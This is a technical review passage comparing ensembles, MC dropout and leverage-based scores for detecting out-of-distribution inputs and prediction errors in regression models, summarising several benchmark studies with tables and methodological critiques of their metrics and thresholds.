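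A slice can also depend on several features at once. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes dividing the Boston housing, concrete and wine datasets each into two clusters of similar rows, then changing the mix of clusters between training and test. This tests a change in how common each kind of row is, but it is a weak test of novelty if both clusters appear in training.

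Taking OOD inputs from a different dataset ensures that they come from another source than the training data. *A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a test in which a model trained on the energy table had to recognise inputs from several other datasets. White wines make sensible OOD inputs for a network trained on red wines, because both tables record the same chemical measurements. With unrelated tables, a column that holds roof area in one may hold cement content in the other. The difference in units alone can then give a nearly perfect AUROC, and few engineers need to detect concrete data entered into a model of buildings.

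**A real shift**, such as data from a new place or period, most closely matches the conditions in which a detector is used. But researchers can't control its size or cause, and many rows from the new source may look just like the old ones. The relationship between features and outcome may also change while the features stay the same, and no score computed from the input alone can detect that.

### A benchmark of real shifts

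Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods on eight image-regression datasets, two with synthetic images and six with real ones. They used the same type of image network and the same training settings throughout, without tuning for any dataset.

They first used validation images to widen or narrow each method's error margins by a fixed amount, as in split conformal prediction, so that the margins covered 90% of the validation answers. The table shows how many answers on the real test images fell within the margins of five common methods, including two kinds of ensemble.

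| Quantity to predict | Training images | Test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth of an area | Satellite images of some African countries | Other African countries | 82–89% |
| Tumour pixels in a brain scan | Randomly chosen scans | Other scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | Hearts at the end of a contraction | Hearts just before a contraction | 60–80% |
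| Pixels in a skin lesion | Austria | Australia | At most about 82% |
| Pixels of cell nuclei in tissue | Two collections | A third, from other hospitals | Mostly 55–70% |
| Pixels of buildings | Two American cities | A rural European area | At most about 81% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six datasets. Coverage was highest on the brain scans, where the split was random, and on the satellite images, where Gustafsson and colleagues think the shift was probably small.

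In the synthetic datasets, the researchers controlled the shift by choosing which outcomes appeared in the training data. For example, they trained networks to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells and tested them on images with 1 to 200. The prediction intervals from an ensemble with noise estimates contained about 59% of the true counts, compared with about 90% when the training images had the full range. With training ranges between these two, coverage fell steadily as the shift grew.

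Gustafsson and colleagues then added detectors that reject unfamiliar images. One used a mixture of four Gaussians fitted to the network's internal activations on the training images, and rejected images in regions of low density. With a single Gaussian, it would rank images the same way as leverage on those activations. They set the rejection threshold at the 95th percentile of the validation scores. The last column of the table below is derived from the other three.

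| Test | Share of images accepted | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Coverage, rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, wider range | 54% | 54% | 89% | About 13% |
| Heart volume | 71% | 73% | 75% | About 68% |

On the synthetic cell images, the detector rejected mainly images whose margins were wrong. It rejected 29% of the real heart images, but the margins for these were nearly as reliable as for the images it kept. Gustafsson and colleagues saw the same contrast between synthetic and real images on the other datasets and could not explain it. They suggest that real images may need a better model of density.

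Gustafsson and colleagues trained 20 networks and drew five ensembles of five networks each from them. The ensembles could share members, so the reported variation between them is probably too small. The comparison didn't include MC dropout.

### What counts as a correct flag

The heart detector's performance depends on whether a flag counts as correct when the input came from another distribution (a **novelty label**) or when the prediction was badly wrong (an **error label**). All the heart test images came from another distribution, and the detector flagged 29% of them, at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. Under the error label, it was only slightly better than rejecting images at random.

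Novelty labels and error labels can disagree about the same input. Suppose a network predicts a heating load of 21 for a building with an unfamiliar shape, and the true load is 21.3. It also predicts 15 for an ordinary house whose true load is 24 because the occupants leave the windows open. A detector that flags only the first building is right about both buildings under novelty labels and wrong about both under error labels.

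Some studies test how well uncertainty scores detect both OOD inputs and prediction errors. *Gradient Boosting Performs Gaussian Process Inference* (2022), which studies models built from many decision trees, uses AUROC to measure how well a score separates a table's own rows from rows of other tables. For errors, it uses the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how well rejecting the most uncertain predictions first removes the largest errors. The two tests can lead to different conclusions. For example, *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) reports that ensembles of such models were useful for detecting OOD inputs but had little advantage for detecting errors.

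Error labels also depend on the predictions. An ensemble's average prediction is usually more accurate than a single network's, so an input may count as badly predicted for one method and well predicted for another. A fair comparison of scores therefore uses the same predictions to define the labels for every score.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested one score against four definitions of the region where a model's predictions are reliable. The score is one minus the ratio of the training-data density at the input to the highest density at any training example. It is 0 where training data are densest and 1 where there are none nearby. Under each definition, an input is in-domain if it meets the following condition.

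- **Chemistry:** By expert judgement, the material resembles those in the training data.
- **Single errors:** The prediction's absolute error is smaller than the mean absolute deviation of the training outcomes, roughly the error from always predicting their average.
- **Grouped errors:** The input belongs to a group whose root-mean-square error is smaller than the standard deviation of the training outcomes. Schultz and colleagues form ten groups by sorting the test inputs by their scores.
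- **Uncertainty estimates:** In the input's group, the model's estimates of its own errors are more realistic than those of a naive model that always gives the average outcome and the overall standard deviation.

They divided each dataset into two or three clusters and withheld one cluster at a time to obtain unfamiliar inputs for the last three definitions. They also used ordinary random splits.

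The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for ensembles of neural networks trained on resampled data. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain, and recall is the share of in-domain inputs that the detector accepts. The numbers in brackets are the areas for a detector that accepts every input. The chemistry results don't depend on the networks.

| Dataset | Chemistry | Single errors | Grouped errors | Uncertainty estimates |
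|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion in metals | 0.68 (0.50) | 0.90 (0.53) | 1.00 (0.47) | 0.31 (0.06) |
| Radiation damage in steel | 1.00 (0.50) | 0.92 (0.65) | 1.00 (0.64) | 1.00 (0.43) |
| Strength of steel | 0.99 (0.50) | 0.68 (0.49) | 1.00 (0.47) | 0.13 (0.13) |
| Superconductors | 0.84–0.97 (0.50) | 0.74 (0.57) | 1.00 (0.36) | 0.32 (0.18) |

For the strength of steel, the same score is almost perfect under one definition of out-of-distribution and useless under another. The chemistry result rests on only 15 unfamiliar alloys, ten of them based on copper or aluminium, so it is less impressive than it looks. The perfect results for grouped errors also overstate how well the score works. Averaging removes most of the chance variation, and because the score itself defines the groups, it separates them perfectly whenever only the highest-scoring groups have large errors. Schultz and colleagues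 acknowledge that the grouping contributes to these results. Single errors avoid this problem but are partly random, so even an ideal detector would appear to make mistakes.

The results also depend on the error cutoff. Schultz and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with a random forest. When they lowered the cutoff for single errors from 1 to 0.01 times the mean absolute deviation, almost every input counted as out-of-domain, and precision fell from 0.93 to 0.19. In another test, they shuffled the outcomes so that the model had nothing to learn. All the data then counted as out-of-domain under the grouped-error definition, although the inputs had not changed.

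### Graded and harmful shifts

Lawal and colleagues have since extended this testing to several levels of shift. Each of their seven tables has a random split, a soft shift and a hard shift along a meaningful variable, such as the outdoor temperature at a power plant. In the soft shift, a row's chance of going into the training data falls as the variable rises, from 82% at one standard deviation below the mean to 50% at the mean and 18% at one standard deviation above it, so the training and test rows still overlap. In five of the hard shifts, the test rows lie entirely beyond the training range. For example, one test set contains buildings with more glazing than any in the training data. The other two hard shifts are to a new type of engine fault and from autumn to winter in air-quality sensor data.

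The target was 95% coverage, but under the hard shift, the 11 methods that always gave a margin covered only 40% to 75% of outcomes on average. However, Lawal and colleagues found that ensembles ranked their errors correctly but underestimated the size of those errors, so an ensemble can fail a coverage test and still give useful warnings.

Other recent work aims to detect shifts that make predictions worse while ignoring those that change the inputs but do little damage. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied this problem in classifiers pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. For each new batch of rows, their method briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its original predictions on the batch while still classifying a set of familiar examples correctly. If this is unusually easy, the method raises an alarm.

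Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 others at detecting harmful shifts and had the best balance between detection and false alarms on benign ones. However, Nguyen and colleagues used known OOD data to choose the learning rates for their main comparison, and they acknowledge that their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover this. The method tests a whole batch at a time, so an engineer couldn't tell from an alarm which predictions to check.

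## Which method has done best in the published comparisons?

Ensembles beat leverage in two comparisons that judged scores by how well they ranked prediction errors. Leverage can do better when the task is to recognise inputs from another source. In Sharma and colleagues' wine test, for example, leverage on a network's gradients separated white wines from red ones better than an ensemble. MC dropout has the most uneven results. It clearly beat ensembles on recordings of brain signals, but in Jabbary and Ghanavati's airflow networks its score hardly varied between inputs.

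The evidence is thin, partly because few researchers had studied OOD detection for regression, as *SDE-Net* (2020) pointed out. That paper's regression test used songs with their release years as the familiar data and rows of the Boston housing table as the OOD inputs. Every method in the test scored inputs by the variance of the predicted mean, so the test did not include leverage scores.

### Studies that come close to testing all three

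Tsymbalov and colleagues' OOD experiment on regression tables compares four versions of dropout, not all three scores. Their OOD results have columns for MC dropout and leverage, but the leverage scores only decide which units dropout keeps. The researchers also trained ensembles, though in regression they tested these only on familiar rows.

Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, came closer. Their networks replace the slow molecular part of a fluid simulation. One network, an autoencoder, compresses the velocities in a small region to a short list of numbers, and a second network predicts how that list changes over time. They compared five sources of uncertainty:

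- an ensemble of six networks with different starting weights
- MC dropout
- a Laplace approximation on part of the last layer
- a Gaussian process
- evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs the settings of a distribution that describes both kinds of uncertainty.

The training data came from the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices form. Ebert and colleagues made three OOD datasets and ranked them from mild to severe. The first came from a distant part of the same flow, where the vortices were dying out. The second came from Couette flow, in which the velocity of a fluid between two plates changes steadily from one plate to the other. The third contained random numbers in a similar range. The researchers averaged the uncertainty over each predicted velocity field into one score and compared the methods by AUROC.

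The ensemble was a strong baseline on the autoencoder. After tuning, the Gaussian process and evidential deep learning also detected the shifts well, and both ran faster than the ensemble. The paper's summary highlights neither MC dropout nor the Laplace approximation.

Tuning made the comparison somewhat unequal. Ebert and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's settings partly for how clearly it separated the OOD test data from the familiar data, and they adjusted the evidential method in a way that slightly improved separation. They made no comparable adjustment to the ensemble. Even after tuning, the Gaussian process gave Couette flow a higher uncertainty than it gave random numbers, because Couette flow lay farther from the training data in the autoencoder's compressed space.

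Ebert and colleagues ran MC dropout with a drop rate of only 0.001 because it barely reduced accuracy. At that rate, about nine in ten passes through a layer of 100 units would drop no units, so a detector would need many passes to measure any variation.

Their Laplace approximation is related to last-layer leverage, but it covers at most 30 weights and ignores correlations between them. If s_j is the sum of the squared training values of activation j, its variance is proportional to

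Σ φ_j² / (s_j + λ).

This formula can't recognise an unusual combination of ordinary values. In the earlier example of compactness and surface area, it would give the ordinary building and the strange one the same score. A poor result for this version would therefore be only weak evidence against ordinary last-layer leverage.

### Ensembles against leverage on five tables

*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* is the fullest comparison of ensemble disagreement with leverage in regression. An applicability domain is the region of inputs where a model's predictions are reliable. The study was motivated by vaccine production at the drug company GSK, where a model predicts batch yield from sensor readings such as temperature, pressure and dissolved oxygen. Production conditions can drift from those in the historical data, and the company wanted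 to know when to distrust the model's predictions.

Khurshid and colleagues used five public tables instead of the company's data. Two contain housing prices, from California and Boston, and the other three cover the energy use of buildings, the physical measurements of abalone (a shellfish), and the quality of red wines. They put 70% of each table in the training set and 30% in the test set. On each table they trained three linear regressions, a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees, a support vector machine and one neural network.

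The ensemble score was the standard deviation of the predictions from several models of the same kind, each trained on a different resample of the training data. Leverage used the raw input features. The experiment tested whether each score was higher for predictions with larger errors. The test rows came from the same tables as the training rows, so none were deliberately unfamiliar.

The main measure is coverage, the percentage of test rows that can be kept before their average absolute error passes a cutoff. To compute it, Khurshid and colleagues sort the rows from the lowest score to the highest and add them one at a time, updating the average error after each row.

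The next table shows an invented example with eight buildings and a cutoff of 2. Both scores rank the same buildings, so the errors are the same but in a different order.

| Buildings kept | Error of the newest, score A | Running average, score A | Error of the newest, score B | Running average, score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 | 3.00 |
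| 4 | 2 | 1.50 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.40 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.00 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 6 | 2.57 | 2 | 2.57 |
| 8 | 6 | 3.00 | 6 | 3.00 |

Score A has a coverage of 75%, because the first six buildings stay within the cutoff. Score B has a coverage of 25%, because one building with a large error had a low score, and the running average never came back within the cutoff.

The cutoff limits error, whereas the percentile thresholds that detectors use limit the score. Khurshid and colleagues computed a cutoff for each score from the 25th percentile of its running averages, then used the average of these cutoffs for all the scores. A score's coverage therefore depends partly on which other scores are in the comparison. A bad score has a high running average from the start, which raises the shared cutoff and increases the number of rows kept under the other scores.

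Their second measure needs no cutoff. They plot the errors in order of score, smooth the plot with a moving average, and add up the distances between the smoothed curve and the model's average error to get an area. If a score is unrelated to the errors, the curve stays near the average and the area is small. They then rescale the areas within each table so that the best score gets 1 and the worst gets 0. They call the result an AUC, but it is unrelated to AUROC.

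These are the results for the two scores. Higher is better in every column.

| Table | Coverage, ensemble (%) | Coverage, leverage (%) | Area, ensemble | Area, leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 47.8 | 67.6 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Boston housing | 68.2 | 60.3 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Energy efficiency | 74.8 | 26.7 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Abalone | 66.9 | 57.9 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Red wine | 52.9 | 27.1 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
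| Average | 62.1 | 47.9 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The ensemble had higher coverage than leverage on four of the five tables. Its lead was modest on Boston housing and abalone but very large on the energy table, where it could keep nearly three times as many buildings. On California housing, leverage had the highest coverage of all 11 scores, about 20 percentage points above the ensemble, but only the fourth-largest area. The ensemble's area was larger, so the choice between the two methods on that table depends on which measure is used.

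The area measure also has serious problems. It counts distances above and below the average alike, so a score that put the largest errors first would do as well as one that put them last. It also depends on how much smoothing the researchers apply. With no smoothing, scores A and B in the example would both get an area of 14, because they have the same eight errors and the order would not affect the area. Khurshid and colleagues chose the amount of smoothing for each table by eye. The reversal on California is therefore a reason to distrust both measures somewhat, but it doesn't prove that the ensemble was better.

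Leverage had the second-highest average coverage, followed closely by the distance to the fifth-nearest training row, at 46.1%. On Boston housing, that distance had a coverage of 71.6%, slightly higher than the ensemble's, and two other scores also slightly exceeded the ensemble. But small differences on Boston housing mean little, because its test set has only about 150 rows and the tables don't show how much the results would vary with another random split.

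The study is weaker evidence about neural networks than the table suggests, because each number is an average over all the kinds of model tested, only one of which was a neural network. The averages also don't show where the ensemble's advantage came from. In linear regression with uniform noise, resampling the training rows makes the prediction for an input vary by roughly σ√h, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and h is the input's leverage. Ensemble disagreement and leverage would then rank the rows in nearly the same order, so most of the ensemble's advantage must come from the other models or from datasets with uneven noise.

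The comparison doesn't include MC dropout. The nearest substitute is a Bayesian neural network that learns a distribution for each weight. For every test row, Khurshid and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of weights and took the standard deviation of the predictions. When they used this standard deviation as a warning score for the other models, average coverage was 44.6%. When the Bayesian network also made the predictions, coverage rose to 67.9%, higher than the ensemble's average.

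They conclude that a score works best when it comes from the model that makes the predictions. This is plausible, and the ensemble score had the same advantage over leverage because its members were the same kind of model as the one under test. But as they acknowledge, coverage also depends on the model's accuracy. The rise from 44.6% to 67.9% may partly reflect better predictions rather than a better score. On Boston housing, coverage was no higher with the Bayesian network's own predictions (38.7%) than with the other models (40.9%).

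Some figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables. The text gives the ensemble's average coverage as 63.1% and leverage's as 45.2%, which would put leverage behind the distance to the fifth-nearest row. It also gives the ensemble's average on the area measure as 0.45, while the table gives 0.94. The tables are the safer source, since their averages match their columns.

### Ensembles and MC dropout on UCI tables

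In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) compared ensembles, MC dropout and their own method, neural activation coverage (NAC), on unfamiliar inputs, using neural networks throughout. They did not test leverage scores.

NAC measures how common a network's internal activity is. For each unit, it computes how strongly the activation affects the distance between the network's prediction and the average prediction, multiplies this effect by the activation, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Franke and colleagues record these values on familiar data and build a histogram for each unit. A new input gets a high warning score if many of its values fall in nearly empty bins. Like last-layer leverage, NAC compares a network's activations with those on familiar data, but it treats each unit separately, so it can miss an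 unusual combination of activations.

The ten UCI tables cover subjects such as wine, concrete, bike sharing and real estate. For each table, Franke and colleagues trained a small fully connected network with 128 units per hidden layer. The ensemble had ten networks, each trained on resampled data, and MC dropout used ten passes. They made OOD rows by raising every feature of real rows by about four standard deviations, plus some noise. They measured the correlation between each score and a label that was 0 for familiar rows and 1 for shifted rows.

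NAC had the highest correlation on six of the ten tables and was mostly comparable with the other two on the remaining four. Franke and colleagues do not say whether ensembles or MC dropout did better overall, because their aim was to test NAC.

There are three reasons to discount NAC's lead. The first is that Franke and colleagues tuned NAC on extra OOD rows that they had made in the same way as the test rows, and they describe no such tuning for the other methods. The winning method in Pequignot and colleagues' comparison on nine UCI tables had a similar advantage.

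The shift is also very easy to detect. Few real rows lie four standard deviations above the mean in even one feature, so a simple range check would catch nearly all the shifted rows. Leverage would probably have done well too. If the concrete table's eight features were uncorrelated, the average squared Mahalanobis distance would be about 8 for familiar rows and 138 for shifted ones.

The third problem is the use of correlation, which can be low even when a score separates the rows perfectly. Suppose four familiar rows all score 1 and four OOD rows score 10, 10, 10 and 1,000. Every OOD row scores higher than every familiar row, so the AUROC is 1. But the Pearson correlation with the labels is only 0.39, because the extreme value dominates the calculation. A method whose scores vary widely among OOD rows can therefore rank below other methods on correlation even if it is an excellent detector.

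Franke and colleagues also measured how well each score correlated with the squared errors on familiar rows. NAC had the lowest correlation on seven of the ten tables. They count this in NAC's favour, as a sign that it responds to unfamiliarity and not to ordinary mistakes. An engineer who wants warnings of bad predictions would instead see it as a reason to prefer an ensemble or MC dropout.

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* includes a smaller test on the energy table. The researchers trained on the table's buildings and used four datasets from other sources as OOD data. Their method, DAB, gives high scores to inputs that lie far from a compressed summary of the training data. They compared DAB only with ensembles of two and four networks, and it beat the ensemble of four on all four OOD datasets.

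The ensemble of four still did well. It scored between 0.967 and 0.977 across the four datasets on the first of the test's two detection measures, so DAB had little room to do better. The ensemble of two scored between 0.875 and 0.916. This gap is not surprising. If the predictions of possible members followed a bell curve, two networks would agree so closely by chance that their uncertainty score was less than a tenth of the true spread for about 8% of inputs. With four networks, this would happen for only about 0.1%. A comparison that gives the ensemble very few members can therefore make another method look better than it is.

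### Leverage and density in models of atoms

The most detailed recent test of leverage-like scores outside tabular data comes from materials science. In *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026) studied neural networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. A simulation uses these forces to move the atoms step by step, and it can drift into arrangements unlike any in the training data with no visible sign.

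They trained three networks on the same 30,000 structures from the OMat24 collection. One network supplied the features for the single-network scores, and all three formed an ensemble. They tested the scores on about 28,000 other OMat24 structures and about 27,000 structures from another collection, SMAX, which they treated as OOD. For each collection, they measured the rank correlation between each score and the error in the force on each atom.

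One of the single-network scores, D-optimality, is closely related to leverage. It selects as many training atoms as there are features, choosing atoms whose feature vectors span as large a volume as possible. A new atom's feature vector is expressed as a weighted sum of those vectors. The score is the largest weight in absolute value, and a score above 1 counts as extrapolation. Leverage relative to the same set of atoms would be the sum of the squared weights.

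Lysogorskiy and colleagues propose a score called CALM, which divides the training atoms of each chemical element into clusters. A new atom's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster, divided by a limit for that cluster set near the upper end of the training distances. With one cluster per element, CALM would rank the atoms of that element in the same order as leverage with an intercept. With several, it can give a high score to an atom in a gap between clusters, where leverage may be low.

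The researchers computed both scores on the last hidden layer and on a richer set of 131 features. They made the richer set by randomly compressing 7,194 numbers that describe an atom's surroundings.

| Score | Features | Correlation, other OMat24 structures | Correlation, SMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | Last hidden layer | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| D-optimality | Richer features | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| D-optimality, by cluster | Richer features | 0.28 | 0.51 |
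| CALM | Last hidden layer | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| CALM | Richer features | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Ensemble of three | Predictions only | 0.72 | 0.85 |

The ensemble performed best by far on both collections, even with only three members. Last-layer prediction rigidity, the inverse of last-layer leverage, did worse than D-optimality and CALM. Grasselli and colleagues had accepted last-layer leverage as a good approximation for atomistic networks, so this result counts against applying their conclusion to all such networks.

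Part of the problem is that the last layer's 65 activations in these networks all derive from 17 numbers. The surroundings of an atom with seven neighbours can vary in 18 independent ways, so different arrangements can produce the same activations. But richer features only partly closed the gap with the ensemble.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues still recommend CALM for simulations, because it adds only a few percent to the computation, while the ensemble requires three networks. Their correlations measure how well each score ranks errors within each collection, not how well it would distinguish the two collections. A score could rank errors poorly but still be higher for almost every SMAX atom than for a familiar one.

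The methods differed less in a separate test of extreme inputs, in which the researchers squeezed and stretched simple crystals far beyond their normal spacing. D-optimality and CALM on the last hidden layer detected both changes, as did the ensemble. But CALM missed the stretched crystals when the researchers compressed the 7,194 numbers without first putting them on a common scale. Those features shrank towards zero as the atoms moved apart, and zero lay inside the range of the training data.

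### Brain signals, where MC dropout won

MC dropout's clearest win over ensembles is in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026). A motor imagery brain–computer interface (BCI) classifies brain signals by the movement a person is imagining. The researchers compared seven detectors and pooled the results over several datasets. The table shows how far MC dropout led each of the others, with a standard error of 0.010 for every difference.

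| Other detector | What it uses | MC dropout's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Several networks | 0.057 |
| Energy | Raw class outputs | 0.069 |
| Softmax | Class probabilities | 0.071 |
| d-KNN | Distance to nearby training examples | 0.094 |
| DDU | Density of the activations | 0.151 |
| DUQ | Distance to a centre for each class | 0.192 |

The lead over the deep ensemble is more than five times its standard error, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain it. The ensemble was only 0.014 ahead of the ordinary softmax score, which could easily be due to chance, so the extra networks brought almost no benefit in this setting.

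DDU is the method in this list most similar to leverage, because it fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations for each class. It did much worse than both the ensemble and MC dropout, which did best. But these are classifiers, whose detectors can use class probabilities as well as disagreement between predictions, so the rankings of MC dropout and DDU are not a good guide to regression.

### Combining ensembles with dropout

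Engineers can combine ensembles and dropout by training several networks with dropout, running each one many times, and pooling the predictions. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) tested this combination, among other methods, on 22 datasets about how the body absorbs and processes drugs and whether the drugs are toxic. The combination had the best average rank on all three measures, one of which judges the error margins in regression.

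The lead held by the combination of ensembles and dropout was often too small to be conclusive. On the regression measure, statistical tests found no significant difference between it and plain MC dropout, the other four kinds of ensemble, or LightGBM, which uses decision trees instead of a neural network. LightGBM and an ensemble whose members have Bayesian last layers, which get their uncertainty from a calculation much like last-layer leverage, each won three of the regression datasets. The combination won fewer but ranked in the top four on every one, so it looks like a safe choice when nobody knows in advance which method will suit the data. However, the study measured the quality of predictions and error margins and did not test OOD detection.

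Tsymbalov and colleagues found the same advantage on familiar rows of eight UCI tables. The table gives the average log-likelihood, where higher is better.

| Table | MC dropout, one network | Ensemble, no dropout at prediction | Ensemble with MC dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.31 | −15.21 | −0.52 |
| Power plant | 0.47 | −7.55 | 0.85 |
| Concrete strength | −0.90 | −7.03 | 0.21 |
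| Energy efficiency | 1.25 | −0.69 | 1.46 |
| Robot arm | 0.04 | −3.16 | 0.70 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| Red wine | −4.92 | −15.35 | −1.92 |
| Yacht resistance | 1.72 | 1.03 | 1.79 |

The combination beat both simpler methods in every table. The plain ensemble did very badly in several of them, perhaps because its margins were too narrow. Overly narrow margins would not affect the order of its scores.

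Tsymbalov and colleagues also tested the uncertainty ranking directly by counting how many of the largest errors fell among the 10% of rows with the highest uncertainty. They compared five kinds of ensemble and counted how often each was among the best. In the main set-up, the plain ensemble was among the best in 29% of cases and the ensemble with ordinary MC dropout in 23%. With three other network designs, the figures were 13% to 21% for the plain ensemble and 27% to 35% for the ensemble with dropout. Dropout therefore helped in three of the four designs, but by much less than the log-likelihoods suggest.

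## Why does the ranking change with the percentile threshold?

A percentile threshold tests a detector at a single false-alarm rate, and one score may detect more OOD inputs at a low threshold while another detects more at a high one. In Tsymbalov and colleagues' UCI results for Boston housing, k-DPP masks detected the most OOD rows at the 80th percentile, but DPP masks were slightly ahead at the 95th. That lead is much smaller than the spread between splits, so this reversal could be chance, but rankings can also change for systematic reasons.

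### How detection rates cross

Suppose two detectors both give in-distribution inputs scores that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A gives every kind of OOD input scores with mean 1.5 and the same spread. Detector B gives half of the OOD inputs scores with mean 5 but scores the other half like in-distribution inputs.

| Percentile | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
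|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | 0.84 | 20% | 74% | 60% |
| 95th | 1.64 | 5% | 44% | 52% |
| 99th | 2.33 | 1% | 20% | 50% |

A has the higher AUROC, 0.86 compared with 0.75, and detects more OOD inputs at the 80th percentile. The two detection rates are equal at about the 92nd percentile, and B detects more above that. Raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile removes almost none of B's detections but more than half of A's, because many of A's OOD scores lie only just above the lower threshold.

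Last-layer leverage would behave like B if half of the unfamiliar inputs produced very unusual activations and the other half produced familiar ones. An ensemble would behave like A if its members disagreed a little more than usual on every unfamiliar input. On other data, leverage could behave like A and the ensemble like B.

AUROC doesn't show the crossing because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%, most of which are too high to accept in practice. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) simulated two scores, each with an AUROC of 0.9. At a false-alarm rate of u, the first has a detection rate of 1 − (1 − u)⁹ and the second has a detection rate of u^(1/9). When the false-alarm rate is 20%, the detection rates are almost equal, at 87% and 84%. They are 37% and 72% when it is 5%, and 9% and 60% when it is 1%.

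### Percentiles of scores and percentiles of errors

When the threshold is a percentile of the in-distribution scores, it sets the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector flags. Some studies instead use a percentile of the prediction errors to decide which predictions count as good. Changing that percentile changes the labels the detector is evaluated against, but not its scores.

The coverage measure in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* uses an error cutoff based on the 25th percentile of the running averages. Khurshid and colleagues chose that percentile heuristically and acknowledge that a different one could change the ranking, which is another reason for caution about leverage's high coverage on California housing. In the earlier example with eight buildings, the two scores had coverages of 75% and 25% at a cutoff of 2,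 but both would have 87.5% at a cutoff of 2.6.

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, varied both kinds of percentile in one experiment. Their network predicts how a wave develops from its starting shape, and the test waves came from a wider range than the training waves. Their warning score comes from a diffusion model they trained, which learns to generate realistic data from random noise and can also estimate how probable an example is. They flag an input if the model's estimated probability for the input and the network's prediction as a pair is low.

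A flag counts as correct if the prediction error is above the error cutoff. The table gives shares of all test waves, with the likelihood cutoffs converted to percentiles of a warning score. In the last three rows, the score cutoff is always 1.5 standard deviations from the median.

| Score cutoff | Error cutoff | Correctly sorted | Large error, not flagged | Small error, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
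| 75th percentile | 95th percentile | 77.0% | 1.0% | 22.0% |
| 95th percentile | 95th percentile | 85.7% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
| 99th percentile | 95th percentile | 85.1% | 10.6% | 4.3% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 75th percentile | 81.3% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 95th percentile | 85.5% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 99th percentile | 86.1% | 2.6% | 11.3% |

Moving the score cutoff from the 95th to the 99th percentile barely changed the share of waves sorted correctly, but it raised the share of missed large errors from 6.1% to 10.6%. In the last three rows of the table, that share fell from 13.3% to 2.6%, although the detector flagged the same waves each time. Raonić and colleagues call these missed errors false positives, so their "false positive rate" is not a false-alarm rate. The experiment varied the cutoffs only for their own score, so it doesn't show whether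 another method would outperform it at other cutoffs.

### Why training scores make a poor reference

A percentile threshold gives the intended false-alarm rate only if the reference inputs score like new ones. Training inputs don't, and for leverage the gap can be calculated exactly. A training example with leverage h would have leverage h/(1 − h) if the engineer left it out of the fit and scored it as new. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), which studies whether an attacker can tell which examples a model trained on, derives this from a standard formula for removing one row from an inverted matrix. In the earlier five-point example, the point at x = 2 has a training leverage of 0.6, which rises to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 when the line is fitted to the other four points.

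The gap grows with the number of features relative to the number of training rows. Suppose there are 500 training rows with independent, normally distributed features, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of the training leverages. The detector would flag about 6% of new familiar inputs with eight features, close to the intended 5%, but more than half of them with 100 features. Leverage on a last hidden layer of 100 units could come close to that higher rate, although the ridge constant λ and near-duplicate units reduce the effective number of features.

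*Forbidden Knowledge and Specialized Training* (2022) found the same pattern in linear regressions. Leverages had a higher mean and variance in test samples than in training samples, and both rose as the models became more complex. A fair number of test cases had leverages above 1, which no training case can have.

Error cutoffs taken from training examples have a similar problem. In linear regression, leaving an example out of the fit multiplies its error by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage. An example with a leverage of 0.6 would therefore have 2.5 times the error if left out. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) uses this formula to get every left-out error from a single fit. Raonić and colleagues took their error cutoff from 32 training examples, so it may be too low, which would make too many predictions on fresh inputs count as bad.

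An engineer could correct last-layer leverage without setting any rows aside by replacing each training score h with h/(1 − h). Held-out rows are safer, because this correction removes each example's influence on the leverage formula but not on the earlier layers, which were also trained on it.

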